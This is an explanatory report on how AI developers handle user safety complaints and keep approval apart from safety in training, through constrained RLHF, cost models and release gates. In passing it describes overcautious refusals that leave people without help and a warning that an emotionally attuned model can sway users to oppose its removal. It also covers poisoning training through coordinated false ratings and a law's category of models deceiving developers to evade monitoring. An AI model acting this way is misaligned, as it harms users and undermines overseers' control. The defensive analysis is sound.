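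If OpenAI had followed such rules, someone would have read Brooks's first email and decided whether the harm he described was serious enough to report. If they chose not to investigate, they would have had to write down why, and a reply about nicknames would have been hard to defend in that record. It is less clear whether his experience would have met the legal test, which requires a death or *serious* injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one.

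AI developers can't copy the entire device system. The US record-keeping rule concerns complaints that a device may have failed to meet its specifications, but a general assistant has no specification for each of the millions of answers it gives. The developer's written safety rules are the nearest equivalent. A company also can't have people check every thumbs-down for serious injury. Collecting reports separately from ratings makes the device approach more practical, because staff can check every report and leave the ratings to automated tools and sampling. A complaint rule still can't catch harm that nobody reports.

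### What laws and app stores require

Most AI assistants are not legally medical devices. Eom and colleagues point out that companion apps can also affect people's mental health without being classified as devices. Other rules require ways to report AI content or incidents, but they cover different things.

| Rule | What people can report | Deadline for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play policy | Offensive AI-generated content | None stated |
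| EU Digital Services Act | Illegal content on hosting services | Timely handling, with no fixed number of days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Google announced its rule for Android apps in October 2023 (9to5Google, *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive*, 2023). The current policy, Google's *AI-Generated Content*, requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report or flag offensive content without leaving the app. Under the policy, developers "should" use the reports to inform their filtering and moderation. The rule covers chatbots and apps that generate images, voice or video. In its explanation of the policy, Google exempts apps that only summarise documents or that add AI to an existing function, such as suggested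 drafts in an email app.

Google's examples of forbidden content include sexual deepfakes, scams and material that encourages self-harm or dangerous activities. Some harmful advice would fall under the last of these, but few users would think to look for it under "offensive". The policy doesn't mention receipts, trained staff or reports from non-users, and it doesn't require a channel separate from ratings. A flag button that leads to an automated filter appears to be enough to comply.

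In the European Union, Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store material that users provide, to let anyone report content they consider illegal. If the person leaves contact details, the service must confirm receipt and tell them what it decided. This is closer to a proper reporting channel than Google's policy, but it covers only illegal content, and bad medical advice to a single adult is usually lawful.

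It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between Search and Platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' inputs and the custom chatbots they make. They proposed this reading to resolve an ambiguity in the law, and regulators need not accept it. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which is a different category (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That category starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million.

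*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the duties that the designation creates for the search function, including risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits and access to data for outsiders. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Auditors could examine how the company handles complaints, but none of the listed duties gives harmed users a new place to send them.

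California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, creates a reporting route outside the company. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public (unofficial text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, both can now submit reports confidentially through an online portal.

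The law recognises four kinds of critical incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

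A *catastrophic risk* is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks carried out without human supervision, or a model that escapes control. A single death could count if it resulted from stolen model weights or loss of control, but not if it followed ordinary bad advice.

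Members of the public are at a disadvantage even when an incident qualifies. They have to explain why it meets the definition, although the evidence may exist only inside the company. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the state will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have.

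SB 53 also requires developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact them. An email address like the one Brooks wrote to three times would probably satisfy this requirement.

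## Sorting reports after they arrive

Even a form made for safety reports will collect complaints about tone, and people will mention dangerous answers in messages mainly about something else. *Triage* means sorting reports by kind and urgency and sending each to the people who should act on it. Reviewers should decide whether a response was safe before they learn whether the user liked it.

### A procedure and four reports

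A developer could handle reports in five steps:

1. A reviewer reads the conversation and judges the response against the written safety rules, without seeing the rating or the report.
2. The reviewer opens the report and looks for facts missing from the conversation, such as another medicine the user takes or what happened afterwards.
3. The reviewer decides whether the complaint would apply to anyone who asked the same question, or reflects one person's taste or circumstances.
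4. The reviewer sends the report to the staff responsible for quality, preference or safety, or to several of them at once.
5. Someone else reads a random sample of the reports that reviewers or automated sorters discarded.

A reviewer who knows that the user was furious may look for a fault, and one who knows the user was delighted may read less carefully. The reviewer therefore judges the conversation before opening the report, and can change that judgment afterward only by naming a fact that supports the change. Reviewers can still take urgent reports first, using the reporter's answer to "How soon?" If a relative sends a report without the conversation, the reviewer has to start from the report.

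Quality staff fix errors and omissions that would affect anyone, such as a wrong release date. Preference staff handle matters of taste, such as length and tone, sometimes by adding a setting. The four invented reports below show how the procedure would work.

| Report | Judgment before seeing the report | What the report adds | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Useless, it won't write my email" (the assistant refused to write a phishing email) | Justified refusal | Displeasure | Preference, if the wording was needlessly harsh |
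| "Your bot was rude and it told my father to double his dose" | Wrong and dangerous | The father may have taken it | Safety, quality and preference |
| "Finally, someone who listens!" (the assistant said it was fine to stop a beta blocker today) | Dangerous | The user may already have stopped | Safety and quality |
| "I said I wanted to die and it ended the chat" | Broke the rule to offer support and crisis contacts | The user may be in danger now | Safety, immediately |

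If the reviewer marks the phishing refusal as justified, that label can stay with the conversation when it enters a training set. The thumbs-down then can't train a reward model to prefer phishing emails, the kind of error that WildReward's refusal correction fixed. For the doubled dose, safety staff would try to find out whether the father took it, quality staff would look for the same error in other answers, and the rudeness would still get attention.

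Reviewers would see the praise for the beta blocker advice only through an audit sample or an automated flag, and flags help only if somebody sees them. OpenAI's safety tools could flag ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks, but "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop," Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. If the support agent who answered Brooks had seen those flags next to his emails, the agent would have been much less likely to reply with advice about settings. OpenAI described better answers for people in distress in its response to Nolan, but did not mention how its staff handle reports.

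Different kinds of danger also need different reviewers. OpenAI has said that when a user plans to hurt others, it sends the conversation to a small team trained on its usage policies. The team can ban accounts, and the company may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. At the time, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. OpenAI detects these conversations automatically, but a developer could route user reports the same way.

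### What an automated sorter can miss

Large products get far more feedback than people can read, so models will have to do much of the sorting. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests two skills that an automated sorter needs: deciding whether a complaint applies to all users, and recognising an answer that has fixed the problem.

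Researchers took English conversations from ShareLM, a collection of chats between people and various models, and used a model to find the complaints. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then classified a complaint as relevant if addressing it would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. It judged 47.9 percent of the complaints relevant. An irrelevant one might come from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only later says it should be vegan.

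A human reviewer checked 165 of these verdicts and marked 86.1 percent as right and 7.3 percent as wrong. The other 6.7 percent concerned subjects the reviewer didn't know well enough to judge. This is a good result, but the reviewer saw the model's verdict and reasoning first, which may have encouraged agreement.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't report how many of the mistakes were complaints the model wrongly discarded. This matters a great deal for triage, because a wrongly discarded complaint may hide an injury, while keeping one by mistake wastes a few minutes. About 8 percent of the verdicts were wrong, excluding those on unfamiliar subjects. If that rate held among discarded complaints, a developer who discarded 5,210 of 10,000 complaints would lose about 400 that applied to everyone.

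The sorting instruction would cause a different problem if a developer used it for safety reports. It includes safety issues as relevant feedback, but it also directs the model to discard feedback "specific to that user's unique context". That makes sense for the vegan pasta, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote the instruction to select feedback for general improvement, and one person's diet shouldn't change everyone's recipe. But if an assistant recommends ibuprofen for a sore back and the user objects, "I'm on warfarin!", the objection concerns a serious danger even though it depends on one person's circumstances. A sorter should therefore check for danger before checking whether a complaint applies to everyone.

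The main experiment tested whether complaints help a model repair its answers. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each revised the answers in 1,000 real cases, once with the user's complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and also compared the two revisions with the complaint hidden.

| Result on real complaints | Large model | Small model |
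|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Problem fixed with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Cases where only the revision with the complaint fixed it | 215 | 274 |
| In those cases, AI judge preferred the revision that fixed it | 34% | 54% |
| In those cases, AI judge preferred the revision that didn't | 63% | 41% |

Complaints helped both models a lot, but the AI judge often failed to detect the improvement. It preferred the large model's unrepaired answer almost twice as often as the repaired one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that Liu and colleagues had found so little benefit from complaints because their automated scoring missed it.

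The real-data results have a serious weakness. When people checked 65 of the model's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem, their agreement with the model was poor (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, after they set aside two unfamiliar cases). Some revisions counted as fixes may not have fixed the problem, and the AI judge may have been right to reject them. The rates of fixed problems are uncertain for the same reason.

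A second experiment avoids much of this uncertainty. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took good answers to 500 difficult questions, mainly about programming and mathematics, and had a model insert four kinds of error. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command, so that the command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The researchers knew what was wrong with each answer, and people agreed much more often on whether a revision had fixed it (0.81).

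Simulated complaints that explained the error raised the large model's repair rate from 86.3 to 95.6 percent and the small model's by more than 30 points. Even just saying "wrong" raised the rates by about 3 and 10 points, respectively, so a thumbs-down without a comment has some value. But in the 205 cases where only the large model's revision made with the complaint repaired the answer, the AI judge preferred that revision just 55 percent of the time. The figure was 81 percent for the small model's 574 such cases, presumably because a strong judge can spot a weak model's mistakes more easily.

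To test this explanation, the researchers had the large model judge the small model's revisions. It picked the repaired answer 88 percent of the time on questions where it could repair the error unaided, and 72 percent of the time where it had needed the complaint. So a model that can't find an error by itself is also worse at recognising the correction. Revisions made without a complaint contained more changes of style, which seem to have influenced the judge.

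This study did not involve sorting safety reports, so applying it to triage is an extrapolation. The risk is that a model deciding which complaints are valid will be least reliable on the errors it would have made itself, and may discard something that only the user knew. For example, if a daughter writes that the pharmacist gave a different dose, her information appears nowhere in the conversation, and the model may accept the assistant's dose and discard her report.

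A model can safely escalate a report to a person, but it should not be able to close a factual complaint just because its output conflicts with the user's claim. A developer can have the model check the claim against an outside source, such as a drug reference, and send unresolved conflicts to a reviewer.

People also need to read some of what the sorter discards. If 1 percent of discarded reports contain a safety signal, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The sample should also include praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed positive feedback, which was reasonable for a study of repairs, but a triage system that did the same would discard the delighted user's message about the beta blocker before anyone read it.

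### When the refusal is the danger

Reports of overrefusal usually belong with quality complaints. An assistant that won't write a harmless joke is annoying, and its developer should fix the problem, but nobody gets hurt. If an assistant won't explain how to stop heavy bleeding because the question is medical, someone may keep bleeding while the user looks for help elsewhere. A refusal is a safety problem when the request was safe to answer, someone could come to harm without the answer, and the assistant offered no other help in time.

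Mental health conversations are harder to classify. An assistant may be right to withhold some information from a person in crisis but still harm them by how it refuses. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal meant to prevent physical harm can leave a severely distressed person isolated, causing psychological harm that may then raise the physical risk. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

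In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals who provide such support. They also interviewed 16 of these 53 participants. Thirteen of the users had experienced refusals themselves. Participants rated the psychological effect of refusals in written scenarios on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' ratings averaged 3.64.

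Both averages are close to neutral, and individual ratings varied so much that the difference between the groups could be chance. The scenarios also came from news reports and Reddit posts, where bad experiences are overrepresented. Participants expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the immediate ones (3.49). If they are right, a complaint sent minutes after a refusal may make the refusal look worse than it will seem a month later. Staff therefore have a reason to follow up, though they should still read the complaint when it arrives.

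Tang and colleagues also argue against judging a refusal from one message. What the user expected beforehand and what happened next both matter. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, for example, a companion chatbot must point anyone who mentions thoughts of suicide to a crisis line, according to *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). But only a minority of people who see crisis line information while searching online about suicide call. The study examines how persistently chatbots keep recommending help after a user declines it, which earlier tests had left out. A reviewer who credits the assistant for giving a phone number and stops reading there could miss that it then abandoned the user.

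Sometimes the assistant will have followed the written rules exactly. If the rules told it to end any conversation about suicide, the refusal in the fourth report was justified under them but may still have done harm. The reviewer should record both the compliance and the possible harm, then send the report to the people who write the rules. Internal scores won't reveal this kind of fault. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported in October 2025 that responses falling short of its "desired behavior" had dropped by 65 to 80 percent. That is a large improvement by the company's own standard, but the company needs evidence from users to find out whether the standard is right.

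### Distress after the loss of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users reacted with grief and anger. One comment quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reads, "I cried all morning. Please let us choose the earlier model again." A reviewer could accurately call this a preference, a report of distress or a demand for choice.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something close to it, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four posts each, so a developer who counted posts would overestimate the number of people protesting. People may also express their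 grief more dramatically on social media because they are writing for an audience.

Losing a choice seems to have turned some of the disappointment into protest. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28 percent used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15 percent of other posts. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were not significantly more likely than others to use the language of grief or friendship.

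OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. The next dispute was about safety. In September the company confirmed that it could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model from the one the user had picked. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers the whole episode using 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 58 percent did not ask for GPT-4o itself. Many wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, and about a fifth of all the posts with demands opposed changes to the model's behaviour, such as the switching and the safety mechanisms. These figures are provisional, because GPT-4o mini labelled the posts and Wu has so far checked only the labels for users' reasons, on 200 posts.

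Users mainly accused OpenAI of paternalism. One post that Lai quotes compares the company to a "tyrant parent" who takes away the plate and claims to know what the child wants. The users had a serious argument, which was that adults had found something that helped them and a company took it away partly because it thought they relied on it too much. If affection for a model counts as evidence that it is dangerous, no satisfied user can speak in its favour.

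GPT-4o may have helped to produce the affection, however. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can influence people to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. The paper regards the protest as grief at a broken attachment rather than a reasoned judgment that the new model was less capable. This view has some support, since users in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied were often very fond of chatbots that were harming them. But it doesn't apply to everyone. Some of Lai's users had lost a tool they had built a business around, and of the posts in Wu's data that gave a reason, 28 percent cited the lack of an equal replacement.

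Users' attachment to GPT-4o doesn't show whether it was safe. To find out, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on whether users liked the model, such as audits of its conversations and accounts from families. A reviewer can act on a report of distress without waiting for this evidence, because a person who has stopped eating since the model disappeared needs help whether or not the model was good for them. The report is a safety signal about the model's withdrawal, and the remedy may be more notice or a gradual transition rather than the model's return. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one.

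OpenAI (2026) mostly treated the complaints as matters of preference and quality. It said that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and had liked GPT-4o's warmth, and that it had used this feedback to shape the personality of later models and add controls for tone. It also promised fewer unnecessary refusals and less preachy answers, and described a future version for adults based on "treating adults like adults". By then only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o each day, roughly 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. The company acknowledged that losing it would be "frustrating" for some of them. That word was probably fair for most, but much too weak for a few, and the people sorting reports have to find those few among the thousands who simply preferred the old tone.

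### False and coordinated reports

Some reports are dishonest. Someone might praise false answers to get them into the next model, or a group might report accurate answers about a vaccine as harmful, hoping the assistant will stop giving them. In the experiments in *LLM Hypnosis*, the number of false ratings mattered more than their share of the total, so a developer can't rely on millions of honest ratings to outweigh the false ones.

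A sensible defence is to limit how much any one account can influence training. With a limit of five ratings per account, 1,000 false ratings would take 200 accounts. The paper tests no defences, however, and a determined group can open many accounts. Developers should therefore also look for sudden surges, near-identical wording and clusters of new accounts. They can keep suspicious ratings out of training until a person has reviewed them.

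Judging the response before opening the report helps here too. A thousand reports about a vaccine answer may get it reviewed more quickly, but they don't make it less accurate.

Coordination alone doesn't prove that reports are false. The #keep4o protest was organised, but the people in it had lost access to the model. In Wu's data, about 13 percent of the posts that made a demand objected to labels such as "delusional", "fake accounts" or "spam". Families in a support group may send similar reports in the same week because the same thing happened to them. Staff can group such reports and count each account once, but they should still read the individual stories.

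The limits should apply to counts and to ratings used in training, but never to whether someone reads a safety report. A simple filter would flag a pharmacist who reports ten wrong doses in a week as suspicious, but that pharmacist may be the developer's most useful reporter.

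## Keeping approval and safety apart in training and release decisions

Once reviewers have judged safety separately, a developer has both approval and safety labels for the same responses. Constrained training keeps the two apart by setting a limit on harm and rewarding approval only within that limit. Its success depends on whether the limit applies to each response or only to the average across responses, and on how reliably the developer's models detect harm.

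### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness before training began. Paid annotators first marked each response as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 kinds of harm such as self-harm, financial crime and privacy violations. They then compared pairs of responses to the same request, once for each quality. If someone asked how to become a serial killer, annotators could rate a detailed answer as more helpful and a refusal as more harmless.

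Annotators agreed with one another 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 62 percent when they gave one overall preference.

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness comparisons. The cost model also learned from the safe and harmful labels. For a pair of responses in which the first is more harmful, its penalty is

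$$-\log\sigma(C_1 - C_2) - \log\sigma(s_1 C_1) - \log\sigma(s_2 C_2),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a response marked harmful and $-1$ for one marked safe. The first term ranks the pair. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, so that zero marks the boundary.

The assistant's training then maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit $d$. To do this, it works with a single expression called a Lagrangian:

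$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[C] - d\right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Training changes the assistant to raise this value and adjusts $\lambda$ at the same time. While the average cost is above $d$, $\lambda$ grows and harm lowers the score more. Once the average drops below $d$, $\lambda$ shrinks and helpfulness has more influence on training.

Alpaca-7B, a small model, gave harmful responses to 53 percent of the test prompts before it went through three rounds of training. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest version to find new requests that got past its safety training, and they also lowered $d$ from 0 to −3. After the third round, annotators judged 2.45 percent of responses harmful. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 89 percent of comparisons.

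For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained versions with seven fixed weights on cost, ranging from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. The middle weights, 1 and 2, improved the model less than Safe RLHF did in GPT-4's evaluations.

These helpfulness labels came from annotators rather than users, but annotators can rate refusals just as harshly. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, has annotators ignore safety when they rate helpfulness and give a bare refusal 0 out of 3. This is reasonable if the cost model works, but if it doesn't, nothing else in the training favours a justified refusal.

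### Limits on each response

In the earlier invented example, adding approval at a weight of 0.1 put a harmful answer ahead of a justified refusal. Suppose the developer instead requires every response to have a safety score of at least 0.9. The refusal scores 1 and the harmful answer 0.2, so this rule excludes the harmful answer whatever weight the developer gives approval.

A limit of 0.1 on the average doesn't guarantee this. If all other responses cost 0, one response in eight could be as harmful as this one. Nor would the harmful answers be a random selection. At any given $\lambda$, training favours the harmful answer over the refusal when

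$$R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{refusal}} > \lambda\left(C_{\text{harmful}} - C_{\text{refusal}}\right).$$

If $R$ includes user approval, the harmful answers that survive will tend to be the ones users like most.

Safe RLHF has a further weakness in that safe responses can offset harmful ones, because it limits the average cost and costs can be negative. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation" and gives the example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. Their average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 although the second response is harmful. Dai and colleagues had started from a limit on every response, but replaced it with an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of everything a model might write.

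The method that Peng, Guo and colleagues propose, RePO, counts only costs above zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C, 0)].$$

With RePO, an exceptionally safe response can no longer make up for a harmful one. One experiment started with a model whose average harm score was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average did not make the model safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

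Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of a model's costs with that of the model before reinforcement learning. The developer chooses which part of the range matters most. One version considers only the worst responses, using a measure from finance called conditional value at risk:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 Q(q)\,dq.$$

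Here $Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of responses do not exceed. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the measure is the average cost of the worst tenth of responses.

The table shows the share of responses that the cost models judged safe.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Safe RLHF | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 44% | 91% | 96% (RePO) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42% | 77% | 91% (RePO) |
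| Qwen2.5-3B | 55% | 93% | 97% (CVaR) |

The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but produced more safe responses, so a developer comparing average costs would have picked the less safe model. The CVaR version was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, as measured by the reward model. RePO did better than Safe RLHF on both safety and helpfulness.

The same cost models that guided the training also scored these results, which probably makes all the methods look better than they are. When GPT-4 judged responses to a partly different set of prompts, it rated 72 percent of RePO's Alpaca responses safe, compared with 51 percent for Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini chose the CVaR version over Safe RLHF in 29 percent of comparisons and chose Safe RLHF in 25 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The models were also small by the standards of late 2026.

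Averages can also hide safety problems in systems other than language models. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tests standard constrained methods on navigation and locomotion tasks and finds safety violations that average costs do not reveal.

Neither RePO nor the CVaR version strictly forbids a harmful response, since both only make harm more expensive. To enforce a real limit, a developer has to check each response. In best-of-$N$ training, for example, it could discard every response whose cost is above the limit $\ell$ before comparing rewards:

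$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i:\ C(x,y_i)\le \ell} R(x,y_i).$$

If no response passes, the developer needs a fallback, such as a refusal with crisis contacts for a request about suicide.

When the training data are pairs of responses, the developer can correct the pairs. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which swaps the winner and loser whenever people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. If only one response in a pair is safe, that response then wins regardless of user preference. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another option, which leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model writes.

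### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods depend on how the cost model scores harm. Suppose a developer trains the cost model on user complaints. Few people complain about advice like the beta blocker answer, so the model might give it a cost of 0.05. The answer would then fall below the limit of 0.1, and its high approval would make it more likely to be selected.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found serious errors in Safe RLHF's cost model. Of the Safe RLHF assistant's responses to 1,000 prompts, the cost model marked only 94 as safe, while a replacement that Pandit and colleagues had trained marked 786. Experts agreed that 714 of those 786 were safe, so the original must have flagged at least 620 safe responses as harmful. Dai and colleagues had measured the original's accuracy at 85 to 96 percent on their own data, which suggests that it performed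 poorly on new kinds of prompts.

Words that sound dangerous triggered many of the original cost model's false alarms. The model flagged a response that told a novelist to "call a locksmith or wait", apparently because it mentioned picking a lock. Pandit and colleagues also attribute false alarms to the comparisons used in training. When both responses in a pair are harmless, the ranking term still raises the cost assigned to the slightly less safe one. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. The replacement model learned only from safe or unsafe labels, on 2,500 examples.

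The other 72 responses that the replacement passed were unsafe, according to the experts. They made up 9 percent of everything it passed, and even a perfectly enforced limit would have let them through. Training could increase that share, because it rewards responses that users enjoy and the cost model wrongly passes. Similarly, in the experiments with simulated users, the assistant still learned from borderline conversations when a judge vetoed the worst ones.

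A cost model also can't detect kinds of harm missing from its labels. None of Safe RLHF's 14 categories clearly covers flattery or confirming a delusion, and the method handles only single exchanges, so it would miss harm that builds up over weeks. Anthropic's reward model hardly penalised disempowering answers, even though its training was meant to favour harmless ones. To cover such harms, developers need labelled examples from audits and reports by families.

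### Other ways to use approval

A developer could use approval only for matters of taste. It might write a brisk and a warm version of an answer, then use ratings to choose the style, either by default or for a particular user. Cheng and colleagues' experiments give this some support, since a warm tone did not significantly affect how right people felt, but endorsement did.

Keeping the content the same is difficult. Meta's training on hearts made its chatbot more cheerful, but it also asked fewer questions. A setting called "supportive" could similarly teach an assistant to agree with everything. Someone therefore has to check that both versions contain the same facts, warnings and questions. The developer would also lose useful information about quality, because users notice many wrong or incomplete answers.

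Ratings are more informative once people know the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of hindsight feedback with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. They simulated the consequences because waiting for real ones could be slow and expose people to harm. In the shopping task, a language model played a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer talked to the chatbot, chose a product and found out whether it met the requirement before rating the chatbot's service. The outcome depended on the actual product, so the chatbot could no longer earn a better rating by lying about the resolution.

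Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each try one of two shopping chatbots. Both came from Llama-3-8B, but one was trained on immediate simulated ratings and the other on hindsight ratings.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
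| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The actual benefit was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. An A/B test that collected ratings right after the chat would have found no meaningful difference between the two chatbots, even though one left its users worse off than if they had bought nothing.

Shopping is an easy case for hindsight ratings, because customers can quickly find out whether a television has 8K resolution. Hindsight ratings still miss harm to other people and deception that the user hasn't discovered, and simulated outcomes include only the harms that the simulating model predicts. Hindsight ratings would therefore improve the reward model but couldn't replace the cost model.

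A developer can train the cost model on labels from reviewers who never see the user's rating. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues had the same annotators judge both helpfulness and harm, so the annotators' liking for an answer may still have influenced their view of its safety. Using different people for each question would prevent this. The study tested separate questions but not separate people, so it is unclear how much this would help.

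Blind reviewers may still mistake flattery for objectivity, as participants in Cheng and colleagues' study did. Reviewers need written rules that mention flattery, and outside sources for checking facts. Careful review is expensive, so a developer would have to reserve it for audit samples and reports of harm. The developer could then use the resulting labels to train a model to score everything else.

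### Release gates

A developer can apply the same separation to release decisions by setting a limit for each kind of harm, testing the new model against those limits, and considering user ratings only if the model passes.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, built a test of this kind into their method. They set aside some prompts during training. Afterwards, the new model answers them, the cost model scores the $m$ answers, and the method calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

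$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of the answers, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ depends on how confident the developer wants to be. If $U$ is at or below the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. The formula doesn't include the reward, so good ratings can't offset a $U$ above the limit.

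This test puts the burden of proof on the new model. Suppose the limit is 0.15 percent harmful responses, and reviewers check 24,000 responses from the earlier invented assistant. Before the update, when 0.1 percent of responses were harmful, the 95 percent upper bound would typically be about 0.13 percent, so the assistant would pass. After the update doubled the harm, the bound would be about 0.25 percent, and it would fail. With only 2,000 responses, the bound for the older version would rise to about 0.22 percent, and even that version would fail. The developer would have to test more rather than treat a lack of evidence as good news. (For harms this rare, an exact binomial bound is more reliable and slightly stricter.)

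Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues ran their method 30 times, allowing at most a 10 percent chance of returning an unsafe model, and it never returned one. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 10 percent. Every model also passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. In single trials with stricter limits, the new method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

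The guarantee covers only the average cost estimated by the cost model, and only while people keep sending the same kinds of prompts. Developers still need audits after release to detect new kinds of requests.

Repeated attempts can also let an unsafe model through a gate. If each unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten will pass. A developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes therefore needs new test prompts for each attempt, or a stricter bound.

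Han and colleagues at Meta suggest an approval gate that would block any model whose predicted rate of heart reactions falls. The gate can't override the separate safety checks, but it can block an improvement, since a model that stops writing phishing emails or flatters people less may well get fewer hearts. It would be better to treat a fall in approval as a reason to investigate than as an automatic veto.

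Small changes in safety are also hard to confirm. A developer would need about 8,500 test prompts for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of 1.4 percentage points in the violation rate, like the one in Meta's test.

OpenAI has promised to let sycophancy block a release even when A/B results are good, which is the same principle as a safety gate. This will work best if the company sets the limit on sycophancy before anyone sees those results, because staff who know that users love a model may be tempted to interpret its safety scores generously.

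### The case for one combined score

A single combined score is simpler, and its weights make explicit how much helpfulness the developer will give up to avoid a given amount of harm. It may also lead to fewer needless refusals. Suppose a cost model assigns 0.15 to a sound explanation of how to stop heavy bleeding because the answer describes a wound. A strict limit of 0.1 would exclude the answer, but a combined score could still favor it because it is useful.

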